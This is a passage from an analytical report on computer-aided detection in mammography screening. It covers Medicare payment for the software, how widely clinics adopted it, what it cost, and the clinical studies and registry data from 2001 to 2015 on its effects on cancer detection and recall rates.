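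Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues studied the law's effects in *Diffusion of Computer-Aided Mammography After Mandated Medicare Coverage* (2010). As Health Imaging's *AIM* reports, they found that manufacturers considered Medicare coverage critical to early marketing and lobbied Congress for it. They suggested that legislators may also have feared appearing to deny women an advance in breast screening. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no body of its own to review the medical evidence.

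The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, opposed the special rates even though its members would receive them. In a letter quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, its chairman, Harvey Neiman, warned Congress that the measure could appear to let companies' interests rather than research decide what care was appropriate. The College also wanted higher payment for all mammograms and worried that money for new technology would come out of the budget for film. A preliminary study of seven large institutions, reported by AuntMinnie, had found that Medicare's rate would have to triple for them to break even on mammography.

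A later law let the Medicare agency add preventive services itself, and after reviewing the evidence, the agency decided not to cover virtual colonoscopy. That decision suggests how it might have reviewed the technology. Fenton and colleagues warned that advocates of new technologies could still avoid such reviews by going to Congress.

### How fast CAD spread

Estimates of CAD's use are based on several groups of women and clinics. Fenton and colleagues used Medicare claims linked to cancer registries. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted all claims in Medicare's fee-for-service programme, which pays for each service separately. HealthDay reports a later study by Fenton's group, and Radiology Business reports a survey of facilities. The 2012 figure comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of regional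 mammography registries.

| Year | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Screening mammograms of Medicare enrollees aged 68 to 89 |
| 2003 | 26.9% | The same |
| 2004 | 39% | All fee-for-service Medicare screening mammograms |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Mammograms in a study of women aged 67 to 89 |
| 2008 | 74% | All fee-for-service Medicare screening mammograms |
| 2012 | 83% | Consortium screening mammograms; counts only those both digital and read with CAD |
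| 2016 | 92.3% | Facilities with digital mammography |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Clinics could not bill Medicare for CAD before April 2001, so that year's claims miss any use in the first three months. The last figure counts clinics instead of women, so a clinic that used CAD on only some of its patients would still count in full. According to MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017), the researchers drew a random sample of 400 from about 8,500 certified facilities and contacted them in 2008, 2011 and 2016. Elmore and Lee, in an editorial summarised by UCLA Health, give the 2016 figure as a share of all American imaging facilities, although the survey calculated it only for digital ones.

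R2 had installed about 55 ImageChecker systems in the United States when Diagnostic Imaging published *R2 Technology installs another ImageChecker*, and about 200 by June 2001, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks to high road in marketing CAD device* (2001). It had shipped more than 400 in all by April 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 passes three-million mark* (2002). The total for the United States and Canada was above 1,000 by September 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 nabs Alaska install, 1,000 mark for ImageChecker* (2003). Most of these systems were therefore installed after Medicare began paying. The counts don't show how much of this growth the fee caused, and clinics that bought a system in early 2001 may already have known that payment was coming.

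### What a clinic could earn

ImageChecker's list price in 1998 was $179,500. Suppose a clinic screened 6,000 women a year and a third of them were on Medicare, roughly the national proportion.

| Fee per examination | Examinations needed to recover the price | Years if only Medicare pays | Years if all insurers pay the same fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.00 (2001) | about 12,000 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| $17.74 (2002) | about 10,100 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
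| $19.13 (2003) | about 9,400 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

These figures leave out running costs and the radiologist's time. If maintenance cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, the clinic would need almost nine years to break even on Medicare's 2003 fee alone, but less than two if every insurer paid. Some private insurers were already paying by June 2001. The fee could make CAD profitable for a busy clinic with well-insured patients, but a small clinic with few patients whose insurers paid might never recover its money. Once a clinic owned the system, it earned the fee on each further examination at little extra cost, so it had a financial reason to run CAD on every woman.

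The price of CAD also changed. Diagnostic Imaging reported an average of $190,000 to $200,000 in 2000, while MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010) put the cost of installation at more than $100,000. At $100,000, a clinic would need about 5,200 examinations at the 2003 fee to cover the cost.

Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD cost Medicare about $19.5 million in 2003, which would cover about a million examinations at $19.13 each. At the same fee, the 4.3 million screening mammograms read with CAD in 2008 would have cost $82 million. Elmore and Lee put the annual cost of CAD at more than $400 million. That would pay for about 21 million examinations at this fee, so their estimate must include a large amount from private insurers.

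Whether the money was well spent depends on how many additional cancers CAD found. In an editorial published with Fenton's study, Karla Kerlikowske of the University of California, San Francisco, used pooled results from earlier research to estimate that CAD would find 50 more cancers per 100,000 women screened and cause 1,190 more false positives. At Medicare's 2003 rate, using CAD for 100,000 women would cost $1.9 million, or about $38,000 for each additional cancer, not counting follow-up of the false positives.

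### Other reasons to buy

Besides payment, CAD spread because radiologists wanted to miss fewer cancers, which is the reason *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* gives for their adopting it. Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, reported that some radiologists doubted that business considerations had much influence. In the same article, Fenton pointed out that the fee was meant to pay for the work of looking at the marks and reconsidering the film.

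Digital mammography made CAD much easier to use, because the images could go to the software without being scanned. In 2008, 91.4% of the digital facilities in the survey had CAD. But the early growth must have come mostly from facilities that scanned film, because CAD reached 26.9% of the Medicare mammograms in Fenton's study in 2003, when only 5% of screening mammograms in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium were both digital and read with CAD. The later switch to digital was not independent of Medicare either, since section 104 had also raised the payment for digital mammograms.

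Radiologists also feared lawsuits. Diagnostic Imaging reported in 2001 that a missed breast cancer was the most common reason for a malpractice suit in the United States, and that judgments averaged $300,000. Richard Anderson, who chaired the malpractice insurer The Doctors' Company, wrote that the prospect of fewer such suits was another reason to evaluate CAD. Law firms had asked R2 how the device worked, but R2 denied selling it to them and kept legal risk out of its marketing.

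*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* argues that Medicare's extra fee was also a response to a shortage of radiologists trained in mammography, which it attributes to low payment. Practices without a second radiologist to read mammograms could use software as a cheaper substitute.

Competition between clinics may also have encouraged adoption, since television coverage had made patients aware of CAD. In 2008, private offices used it on 81% of Medicare screening mammograms and hospitals on 70%. The gap is consistent with a commercial motive, but it is modest, and private offices and hospitals differ in other ways.

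Fear of lawsuits and the shortage of readers already existed in the late 1990s, when few clinics bought CAD, so neither can explain the timing of its spread, but they help explain why so many clinics responded to a fee of less than $20. The fee probably let clinics justify buying the second reader they already wanted. Its exact effect is hard to measure because Medicare began paying in every state at the same time, which left no unpaid group for comparison. Richman, Long and colleagues (2022) could make such a comparison for tomosynthesis in *Insurance Coverage Mandates and the Adoption of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, because only some states required insurers to cover it. Across 9.6 million screening mammograms, they found that these requirements were associated with greater use.

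European programmes offer only a rough comparison with the United States, because they differed in both payment and staffing, and the effects of the two cannot be separated. AuntMinnie's *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market* notes that R2 would have to secure payment country by country, though the company expected radiologists to buy its system even without a fee. Most European programmes used double reading, so CAD would either add to their costs or have to replace the second reader, which would require evidence that it was as good.

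### The end of the separate fee

Medicare first reduced the CAD fee and then stopped paying it separately. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the reduction came from a revised calculation of practices' costs, and physicians objected that women's health would suffer. Diagnostic Imaging also reported that Fenton called on Congress in 2015 to end the benefit altogether.

Medicare stopped paying a separate fee for CAD on 1 January 2017. The American Medical Association's coding panel had replaced the old codes for mammograms and CAD with combined ones, and Medicare adopted the combined definitions in its 2017 payment rule (Federal Register, 2016). Elmore and Lee date the end of payment to 2018, probably because Medicare applied the new definitions to its existing digital codes for a year, as its computers could not yet process the new code numbers. EmblemHealth (2016), a private insurer, announced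 the same change for January 2017.

Medicare's new mammography payment still included some of the money it had been paying for CAD. Medicare set the radiologist's part by adding the values for reading a mammogram and for using CAD, and kept the technical part at the existing rate for digital mammography. AuntMinnie's *Final 2017 MPFS rule has some good news for radiology* reports that the value of a screening mammogram stayed the same. Because a single code now covered both mammography and CAD, a clinic could no longer earn more by running the software, and a radiologist who had never used CAD now received the payment for its use.

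The agency explained the change in terms of coding and costs. By then CAD was standard equipment in American mammography rooms. The professional committee that advises Medicare on payment listed a CAD server and an ImageChecker licence among the things a typical room needs. The agency postponed using that list to set rates, partly because doing so could have cut the technical payment by up to half and reduced women's access to screening.

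It is not clear whether clinics used CAD less after 2017. The share of digital facilities that had it barely changed between 2008 and 2016, but the survey ended before Medicare stopped paying the fee. Clinics that already owned the software had little to gain by giving it up, while those buying new equipment had lost a financial reason to include it.

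## The first studies in working clinics and why they disagreed, 2001 to 2008

While American clinics were buying CAD, researchers published the first sizeable studies of its effect on women who came for screening. A study in Texas attributed a 19.5% increase in detected cancers to the software. Another study, of seven clinics that installed it, found almost no increase in detected cancers and about 30% more recalls. The studies compared CAD with different things, and most included too few cancers to settle whether it helped.

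### Two readings in one sitting

Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey ran the Texas study at a community breast centre in Plano and published it in 2001. Over one year, 12,860 women had mammograms there. One of two breast radiologists read each mammogram unaided, then looked at ImageChecker's marks and decided again. The radiologists found 41 cancers unaided, and the marks led them to another eight, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. Freer and Ulissey report that the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

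That is about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer, almost the same as the 20 recalls per cancer in the unaided readings. If the marks had only made the radiologists more willing to recall women, the added recalls should have found cancer less often than the original ones. Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, writes in *Measuring the Clinical Impact of CAD on Screening Mammography* that an equal rise in cancers and recalls is consistent with a reader who has become better at telling women with cancer from women without it. Nishikawa held shares in R2 and received royalties from it.

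The share of cancers at an early stage (0 or I) rose from 73% to 78%, which is possible only if all eight added cancers were at those stages. Stage 0 includes DCIS, and Freer said the software's ability to find small clusters of calcifications, a common sign of DCIS, had a "profound effect" on the results. Some of the eight might therefore never have caused harm.

A weakness of sequential studies like this one is that radiologists know during the first reading that they will get a second look. When Freer presented the results in 2000, Nishikawa suggested that the radiologists might have overlooked calcifications because the software was so good at finding them. If so, the study credited CAD with cancers that the same radiologists would have found without it. In a later talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011), Nishikawa said that radiologists in a study may also read more carefully than usual before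 they see the marks, which would create the opposite bias. This is a possible problem in ROSE-2 as well. Nishikawa could not tell from the literature which bias was at work.

Eight cancers is also such a small number that, from chance alone, the true gain could have been anywhere from 8% to 38%. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), Morton and colleagues reported a similar study of 21,349 mammograms. The marks again helped radiologists find eight more cancers, but they had already found 105 without the marks, so the gain was 7.6%.

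### Before and after installation

Researchers can avoid the second-look problem by comparing mammograms from before and after a clinic installs CAD, because radiologists read each mammogram once, in their usual way. David Gur and colleagues did this in 2004 with the records of 24 radiologists at an academic practice. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 women without CAD (56,432 mammograms) and 3.55 per 1,000 with it (59,139 mammograms). Their recall rate was 11.4% in both groups.

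*Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, Elmore and Carney's (2004) editorial on the study, pointed to the difficulty of moving from the enriched test sets used for FDA approval to screening in practice. But a before-and-after comparison also reflects every other change at the clinic, such as new staff or a different mix of women. A fall in the number of women with cancer could hide a gain from the software.

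The average also hides a difference between readers. With CAD, the seven busiest radiologists found slightly fewer cancers and recalled fewer women, so the other 17 must have found slightly more cancers and recalled more women. Chance could explain both differences, but they also fit the idea that CAD changes the decisions of less practised readers most.

### Seven clinics that installed ImageChecker

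In April 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a larger comparison in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), the study covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. The researchers linked the mammograms to cancer registries so they could also count cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative reading. Seven of the facilities installed ImageChecker during the study and used it for an average of 18 months.

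| | 36 facilities without CAD | Seven adopters, before | Seven adopters, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Cancers diagnosed within a year | 1,757 | 438 | 156 |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
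| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Of these, invasive | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Of these, DCIS | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The clearest result is the increase in recalls and biopsies. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, and chance is very unlikely to explain either increase. The seven adopters had at first recalled fewer women than the other facilities, so some drift towards the average would not be surprising, but their recall rate rose well above that average. Fenton and colleagues' main analysis adjusted for factors including the women's age and breast density and the radiologists' experience. It did not adjust for the calendar year, so a general rise in recall rates over the period could explain part of the increase.

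For every 1,000 women, the seven clinics recalled 31 more and found about 0.05 more cancers, or roughly 600 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated a much lower 156 false recalls, along with 14 unnecessary biopsies, for each additional woman diagnosed.

The two figures differ because slightly fewer women had cancer in the period with CAD, 5.0 per 1,000 compared with 5.2 before. Fenton and colleagues seem to have removed that difference by applying the changes in sensitivity and specificity to a single group of women. Among 1,000 women with 5.1 cancers, those changes mean 0.18 more cancers found and 30 more healthy women recalled, or about 160 recalls for each extra cancer.

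Both figures are very imprecise because they depend on the 156 cancers in the CAD group, of which radiologists found 131 and missed 25. By a rough calculation that allows only for chance, CAD's effect on the number of cancers found per 1,000 women could have been anywhere from a 17% fall to a 24% rise. A 24% rise would have meant about 30 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, not much worse than the 24 recalls per cancer before CAD, while a 17% fall would have meant that the clinics recalled more women and found fewer cancers. Fenton and colleagues estimated that reliably measuring the effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

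They also concluded that CAD reduced overall accuracy, because the adjusted AUC across all 43 facilities was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. This conclusion is less convincing than the rise in recalls. Nishikawa told Diagnostic Imaging that the curve behind these figures "looks incorrect to me" and that the finding contradicted all other clinical data (*Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection*, 2007).

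The study's unadjusted figures give some support to this doubt. On the equal-bell-curve model, the seven clinics had an AUC of about 0.935 both before and after installation, which suggests that their radiologists simply recalled women more readily. The lower adjusted AUC must come from something other than the decision whether to recall, perhaps the finer grades of suspicion the radiologists recorded or the statistical adjustment.

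### Where the results conflict

The ranges of uncertainty for cancer detection overlap across the four studies that compared readings with and without CAD, although their results seem to disagree. The ranges below are rough calculations from the number of cancers, except for Gur's, which comes from the study.

| Study | Change in cancers found | Range that chance allows |
|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | +19.5% | +8% to +38% |
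| *Screening mammograms* | +7.6% | +3% to +15% |
| Gur and colleagues | +1.7% | −11% to +19% |
| Fenton and colleagues | +1.3% | −17% to +24% |

A true gain of about 10% would fit all four. The recall results are harder to reconcile. Recalls by Gur's radiologists did not rise with CAD, give or take 11%, while recalls at Fenton's seven clinics rose by about 30%. With tens of thousands of mammograms in each study, chance cannot explain the gap. Either the radiologists used the software differently or something else changed at one of the sites.

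### The arguments of 2007

Fenton's study alarmed radiologists and CAD manufacturers. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports that private insurers threatened to cut their payments for CAD. Many of the objections to the study concerned the radiologists' experience. In the accompanying editorial, Ferris Hall of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center wrote that one possible flaw was the failure to assess how long it takes to adjust to CAD.

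Fenton gave three answers, reported in Ridley (2007), *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Leaving out each clinic's first three months with CAD hardly changed the results. The effects showed no sign of fading over time. If learning took longer than 18 months, that would itself be an important finding.

Eighteen months may not have taught these radiologists much, however. According to Yee, they had each read an average of only 821 mammograms with CAD. The 156 cancers come to about four for each of the 38 radiologists, including perhaps one that the radiologist would have missed without CAD. The radiologists saw false marks every day but had almost no chance to see CAD mark a cancer they had missed. This strengthens the objection that they were inexperienced, but it also strengthens Fenton's reply, because radiologists who read few mammograms would need many years to gain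 that experience.

Critics also objected that the clinics with and without CAD were too different to compare. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, said that the radiologists using CAD were less experienced, while Nishikawa said they were generally more experienced. The study's figures support Destounis. Radiologists with under ten years' experience read 27% of the mammograms in the CAD group, against 17% at facilities that never had CAD. Differences between the clinics matter for the AUC, which draws on all 43 facilities, but they matter much less for the rise in recalls, which appears within the same seven clinics, where the women and the radiologists stayed much the same.

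Researchers also disagreed about DCIS, which made up 28.1% of the cancers found before CAD was installed and 37.4% of those found after. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, saw the increase as a benefit because CAD was catching cancers earlier and most DCIS would become invasive. Fenton replied that many cases might be overdiagnosed, and that ordinary screening might catch others at an early invasive stage.

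The rise in DCIS as a share of all cancers was barely statistically significant. The increase in DCIS cases per 1,000 women could have been due to chance, although the American College of Radiology (2007) described the increase in DCIS detection as statistically significant. The 12% fall in invasive cancers could also have been due to chance, and it is poor evidence of earlier detection. Finding more DCIS could prevent invasive cancers in later years, but the clinics had used CAD for only 18 months on average.

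Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, noted that fewer cancers were found after a negative mammogram when CAD was used, a possible benefit that had received less attention. The counts imply an encouraging fall from about 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 women. But only 25 such cancers occurred in the CAD group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the disagreement was about what the study should have measured. The College objected that its design could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD. Fenton told Diagnostic Imaging that earlier favourable studies might reflect use according to the instructions, whereas this one measured how radiologists used CAD in the community. Carl D'Orsi had worked on both Fenton's study and the ImageChecker study used for approval, and held shares in R2. He had heard of radiologists who used CAD as the first reader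 instead of the second. A sequential study cannot show the effect of this misuse because, like the approval studies, it requires radiologists to read the mammogram before they see CAD's marks, as the label instructs.

### CAD against a second radiologist

Two studies published in 2008 tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two radiologists. In CADET II, the more rigorous of the two, Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English screening centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28 (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008). Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from women whose mammograms were read both ways.

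Of the 227 cancers that either procedure detected in that group, double reading found 199 and single reading with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for single reading with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference. A review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, puts the group at 28,204 women, so single reading with CAD recalled about 140 more women than double reading and found one fewer cancer.

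The two procedures found nearly the same number of cancers, but often different ones. The review notes that both found 170, so 29 were found only by double reading and 28 only by single reading with CAD. These three numbers add up to 227, so the total includes no cancers that both procedures missed. Including interval cancers would therefore lower the sensitivities of 87.7% and 87.2% that Gilbert and colleagues reported.

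Gilbert and colleagues also addressed the second-look problem. As Nishikawa explained in the 2011 talk, they withheld the software's output in a small fraction of cases so that radiologists could never be sure it would be there to catch their mistakes.

The trial had no group whose mammograms were read by one reader without CAD, the standard practice in most American clinics, so it could not show how much CAD added to single reading. If a single unaided reader would have found 180 of the 227 cancers, CAD added 18 and closed most of the gap with double reading. If that reader would have found 197, CAD added one. The trial's results are compatible with either. Gilbert and colleagues nonetheless suggested that where single reading was standard, CAD could raise detection to the level of double reading, as quoted by Yee (2008) in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*.

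The other study did include figures for a single reader. Matthew Gromet's practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, used double reading until 2003, then switched to single reading with CAD. Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, reviewed 231,221 mammograms from 2001 to 2005. The same nine radiologists did the first reading in the earlier period and all the CAD readings in the later one. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

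| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Cancers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 0.94 |
| Double reading | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 0.61 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 0.45 |

Gromet concluded that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. The small increase is plausible for these readers, who had each read an average of 13,201 mammograms with CAD, sixteen times as many as the readers in Fenton's study. But the nine-point gain in sensitivity is misleading, because readers using CAD found only 2% more cancers per 1,000 women than the first reader did.

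The first reader's sensitivity looks low because a second radiologist found the cancers the first had missed. When a radiologist reads alone, a missed cancer may go unnoticed for more than a year, and the statistics then count the negative reading as correct. Without the second radiologist's finds, the first reader's sensitivity would have been about 87% and the gain from CAD about three points, which is close to what Fenton and colleagues measured.

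Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that the same undercounting made CAD look worse in Fenton's study than it was. In Levman's example, a centre finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 surface after a negative mammogram, so sensitivity is 80%. CAD then finds 100 more that would otherwise have gone undetected until a later screen. The centre now finds 12.5% more cancers, but sensitivity rises only to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100). Counting those 100 as missed in the period before CAD would lower the earlier sensitivity to 72.7% (800 out of 1,100).

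This is a sound criticism of the sensitivity figures, but Levman goes too far in concluding that CAD was helping. Radiologists with CAD also miss cancers that surface only after more than a year, and Levman's correction leaves these out. The undercounting also cannot explain why the number of cancers found at Fenton's clinics barely rose.

### Why the detection rate may stay flat

Nishikawa had an explanation for that too. Any cancers that an aid finds early are no longer there to find at the next screening round, as with the 80 cancers in the Second Look study. The talk reported by AuntMinnie used a simple model in which 100 new cancers appear every year. Unaided radiologists miss 20 of them and find those 20 a year later. With CAD, they miss only 10.

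| Year | New cancers | Left from the year before | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Second year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Each later year | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The total rises by 10% for one year and then returns to 100, even though CAD has permanently halved the number of missed cancers. A sequential study in the second year would still show a gain of 11%, because the radiologists would find 90 cancers before seeing the marks (80 new ones and the 10 left from the year before) and 10 more after seeing them. So in the model, a sequential study and a before-and-after study of the same software can produce different results and both be correct.

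Nishikawa concluded that researchers should disregard before-and-after studies when judging CAD. From seven large sequential studies, Nishikawa calculated that CAD increased cancers found by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. AuntMinnie's account also gives 5.3% for the increase in cancers found, without explaining the difference.

The model gives good reason not to expect a lasting rise in the detection rate, but it is not evidence that CAD works, because a useless aid would also leave the rate flat. It also explains only part of Fenton's result. The model predicts a 10% rise in the first year of use, and more than half of the seven clinics' time with CAD fell within their first year. It therefore implies an average rise of at least 5% over the whole period, but Fenton and colleagues observed 1.3%. Chance could account for the difference.

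Unlike extra cancer detections, extra false alarms can continue after the first year. If CAD leads a clinic to recall 31 more healthy women per 1,000, it may do so at every screening round. In return, a few women are diagnosed a year earlier, and whether that justifies the extra recalls depends on how much the earlier diagnosis helps them.

If CAD leads to earlier diagnosis, the cancers radiologists find should be smaller and at an earlier stage. Nishikawa proposed size and stage as the proper measures for before-and-after studies. Tommy Cupples, a radiologist who had studied CAD, made a similar point in criticizing Fenton's study in 2007, and Fenton agreed that researchers needed such data.

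The expected shift toward early-stage cancers is small, however. In Nishikawa's model, 20 of every 100 cancers are found a year late before CAD, and 10 of every 100 afterwards. If 80% of promptly found cancers are at an early stage, but only 60% of those found a year late, the early-stage share would rise from 76% to 78%. A study would need about 7,000 cancers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. At the detection rates of Fenton's clinics, that would take more than 1.6 million mammograms per group. Fenton's team looked for such a shift in a total of 1.6 million mammograms and reported in 2011 that it had found none, according to *In CAD We Trust?* (Yeager, 2012).

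## The large registry studies, 2011 to 2015

Fenton's 2007 study included only 31,186 mammograms read with CAD, too few to show whether the software helped radiologists find more cancers. Three larger comparisons followed in 2011, 2013 and 2015, and none found more invasive cancers with CAD. The first two, based mostly on film, found more false alarms or follow-up tests. The third used only digital images and found no such increase.

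### How researchers learn of missed cancers

A clinic knows how its radiologists read each mammogram, but it may never hear about the cancers they missed. A woman with a negative result may notice a lump eight months later and go to a different hospital. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network funded by the National Cancer Institute, identifies such cancers by linking two sets of records.

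Clinics in the network send the radiologist's assessment of each mammogram to a regional mammography registry, along with the woman's age, breast density and answers to a questionnaire. The registry matches these records against those of a state or regional cancer registry, which covers everyone in its area. Researchers follow each woman for 12 months or until her next screening mammogram, whichever comes first. If a doctor diagnoses cancer in that time, a positive reading counts as a cancer found and a negative one as a cancer missed.

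By September 2015 the consortium had records of 14.3 million mammographic examinations and 154,000 breast cancers, according to Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Studies of CAD need large samples because the software can help only with cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss. In the talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011), Nishikawa estimated that radiologists probably miss fewer than one cancer per 1,000 women screened, and concluded that a CAD study must be at least five times as large as other studies of screening mammography.

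A large sample does not remove every source of error. Clinics decided for themselves whether to install CAD, so those with and without it may differ in other ways. The studies also do not count a missed cancer unless someone discovers it during the follow-up period, the flaw in sensitivity figures that Levman (2013) criticised.

### Film mammograms at 90 facilities

Fenton and colleagues published the first of the three studies in July 2011. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that the study covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 consortium facilities between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities installed CAD and used it for an average of 28 months during the study. Some were probably among the seven adopters in the 2007 study, which drew on the same network and overlapping years, so the two studies are not fully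 independent.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio is the odds with CAD divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Measure | Odds ratio with CAD | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.87 | Yes |
| Positive predictive value | 0.89 | Yes |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 1.06 | No |
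| Sensitivity, invasive cancers only | 0.96 | No |
| Sensitivity, DCIS only | 1.55 | No |
| Cancers found | 1.01 | No |
| Invasive cancer at stage I instead of later | 0.97 | No |
| Invasive tumour of 15 mm or less | 0.92 | No |

For a clinic with an initial false-positive rate of 8%, an odds ratio of 0.87 for specificity means a rise to about 9%, or 11 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. That is about a third of the increase in the 2007 study. Unlike the earlier analysis, this one adjusted for calendar year, so a general rise in recalls over the period is unlikely to explain the increase.

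The unadjusted figures look much worse for CAD. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that invasive cancers found per 1,000 mammograms fell from 2.8 before CAD to 2.3 afterwards, a drop too large to be due to chance. The software probably did not cause this drop, because the mammograms read with CAD came later, and breast cancer became less common in the United States after 2002, when many women stopped taking hormone therapy. The overall detection rate had also fallen, from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000, but that difference disappeared once Fenton and colleagues adjusted for the year, hormone therapy and other factors.

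Fenton and colleagues also looked for the shift to smaller, earlier-stage cancers that Nishikawa expected from CAD. Among invasive cancers, neither the share of small tumours nor the share at stage I rose, and both odds ratios were slightly below 1. The study was too small to rule out a shift of a percentage point or two. The researchers concluded that CAD, as clinics were using it, might have little or no effect on deaths from breast cancer.

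### Older women and DCIS

For the 2013 study, Fenton's group used Medicare claims linked to federal cancer registries. Claims record which tests and diagnoses followed a mammogram but not how the radiologist read it, so the group could not calculate sensitivity. Yee reports in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* that the study covered 409,459 mammograms from 163,099 women aged 67 to 89.

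Women screened at sites with CAD had 17% higher odds of a DCIS diagnosis. At a rate of one DCIS case per 1,000 mammograms, that would mean about 17 more diagnoses per 100,000 mammograms. The odds were also 28% higher for a further diagnostic mammogram, 7% higher for an ultrasound and 10% higher for a biopsy.

The number of invasive cancers did not differ, which under Nishikawa's model is weak evidence about whether CAD works. Stage is more informative, and the stage results are the most favourable to CAD in any of the three studies. Women at sites with CAD had 6% higher odds of stage I cancer and 8% lower odds of cancer at stages II to IV. Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction Nishikawa's model predicts.

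The 2011 study found no such shift, and this shift has other possible explanations. Women at clinics with CAD may have attended screening more regularly, which would also lead to their cancers being found earlier. Some of those clinics may have moved from film to digital images sooner. In the Australian state of New South Wales, screening found 0.77 DCIS cases per 1,000 screens with film and 1.31 with digital images, an increase of about 70%, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. If digital images were only ten percentage points more common in the CAD group, that effect alone would raise DCIS diagnoses by about 7%.

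Whether finding more DCIS helps a woman depends partly on her age. Fenton told Yee that one can be more confident that treating DCIS prevents an invasive cancer when the woman is in her forties, but that the benefit is questionable for an 80-year-old. The ASCO Post quotes the researchers as calling the long-term implications for Medicare patients "uncertain".

### Digital mammograms with and without CAD

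Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that scanning film could introduce noise and make the software perform worse. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, avoided the problem by using only digital mammograms. They compared 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. The mammograms came from 323,973 women at 66 consortium facilities, and 271 radiologists read them.

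| | With CAD | Without CAD | Adjusted odds ratio and range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.04) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.99 (0.84 to 1.15) |
| Of these, invasive | 2.91 | 3.05 | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.08) |
| Of these, DCIS | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.39 (1.03 to 1.87) |
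| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.87 to 1.50) |

The ranges show how large a benefit the study could have missed. The range for cancers found excludes a 20% gain, like the one in Freer and Ulissey's study, but includes a 10% gain. The range for sensitivity extends to an improvement of only about one percentage point.

Nishikawa's model can account for the flat detection rate, but a useful aid should still have reduced interval cancers. Their rate was slightly higher with CAD, though the difference could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 13%, and even a useful aid might not have achieved more, because some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier image.

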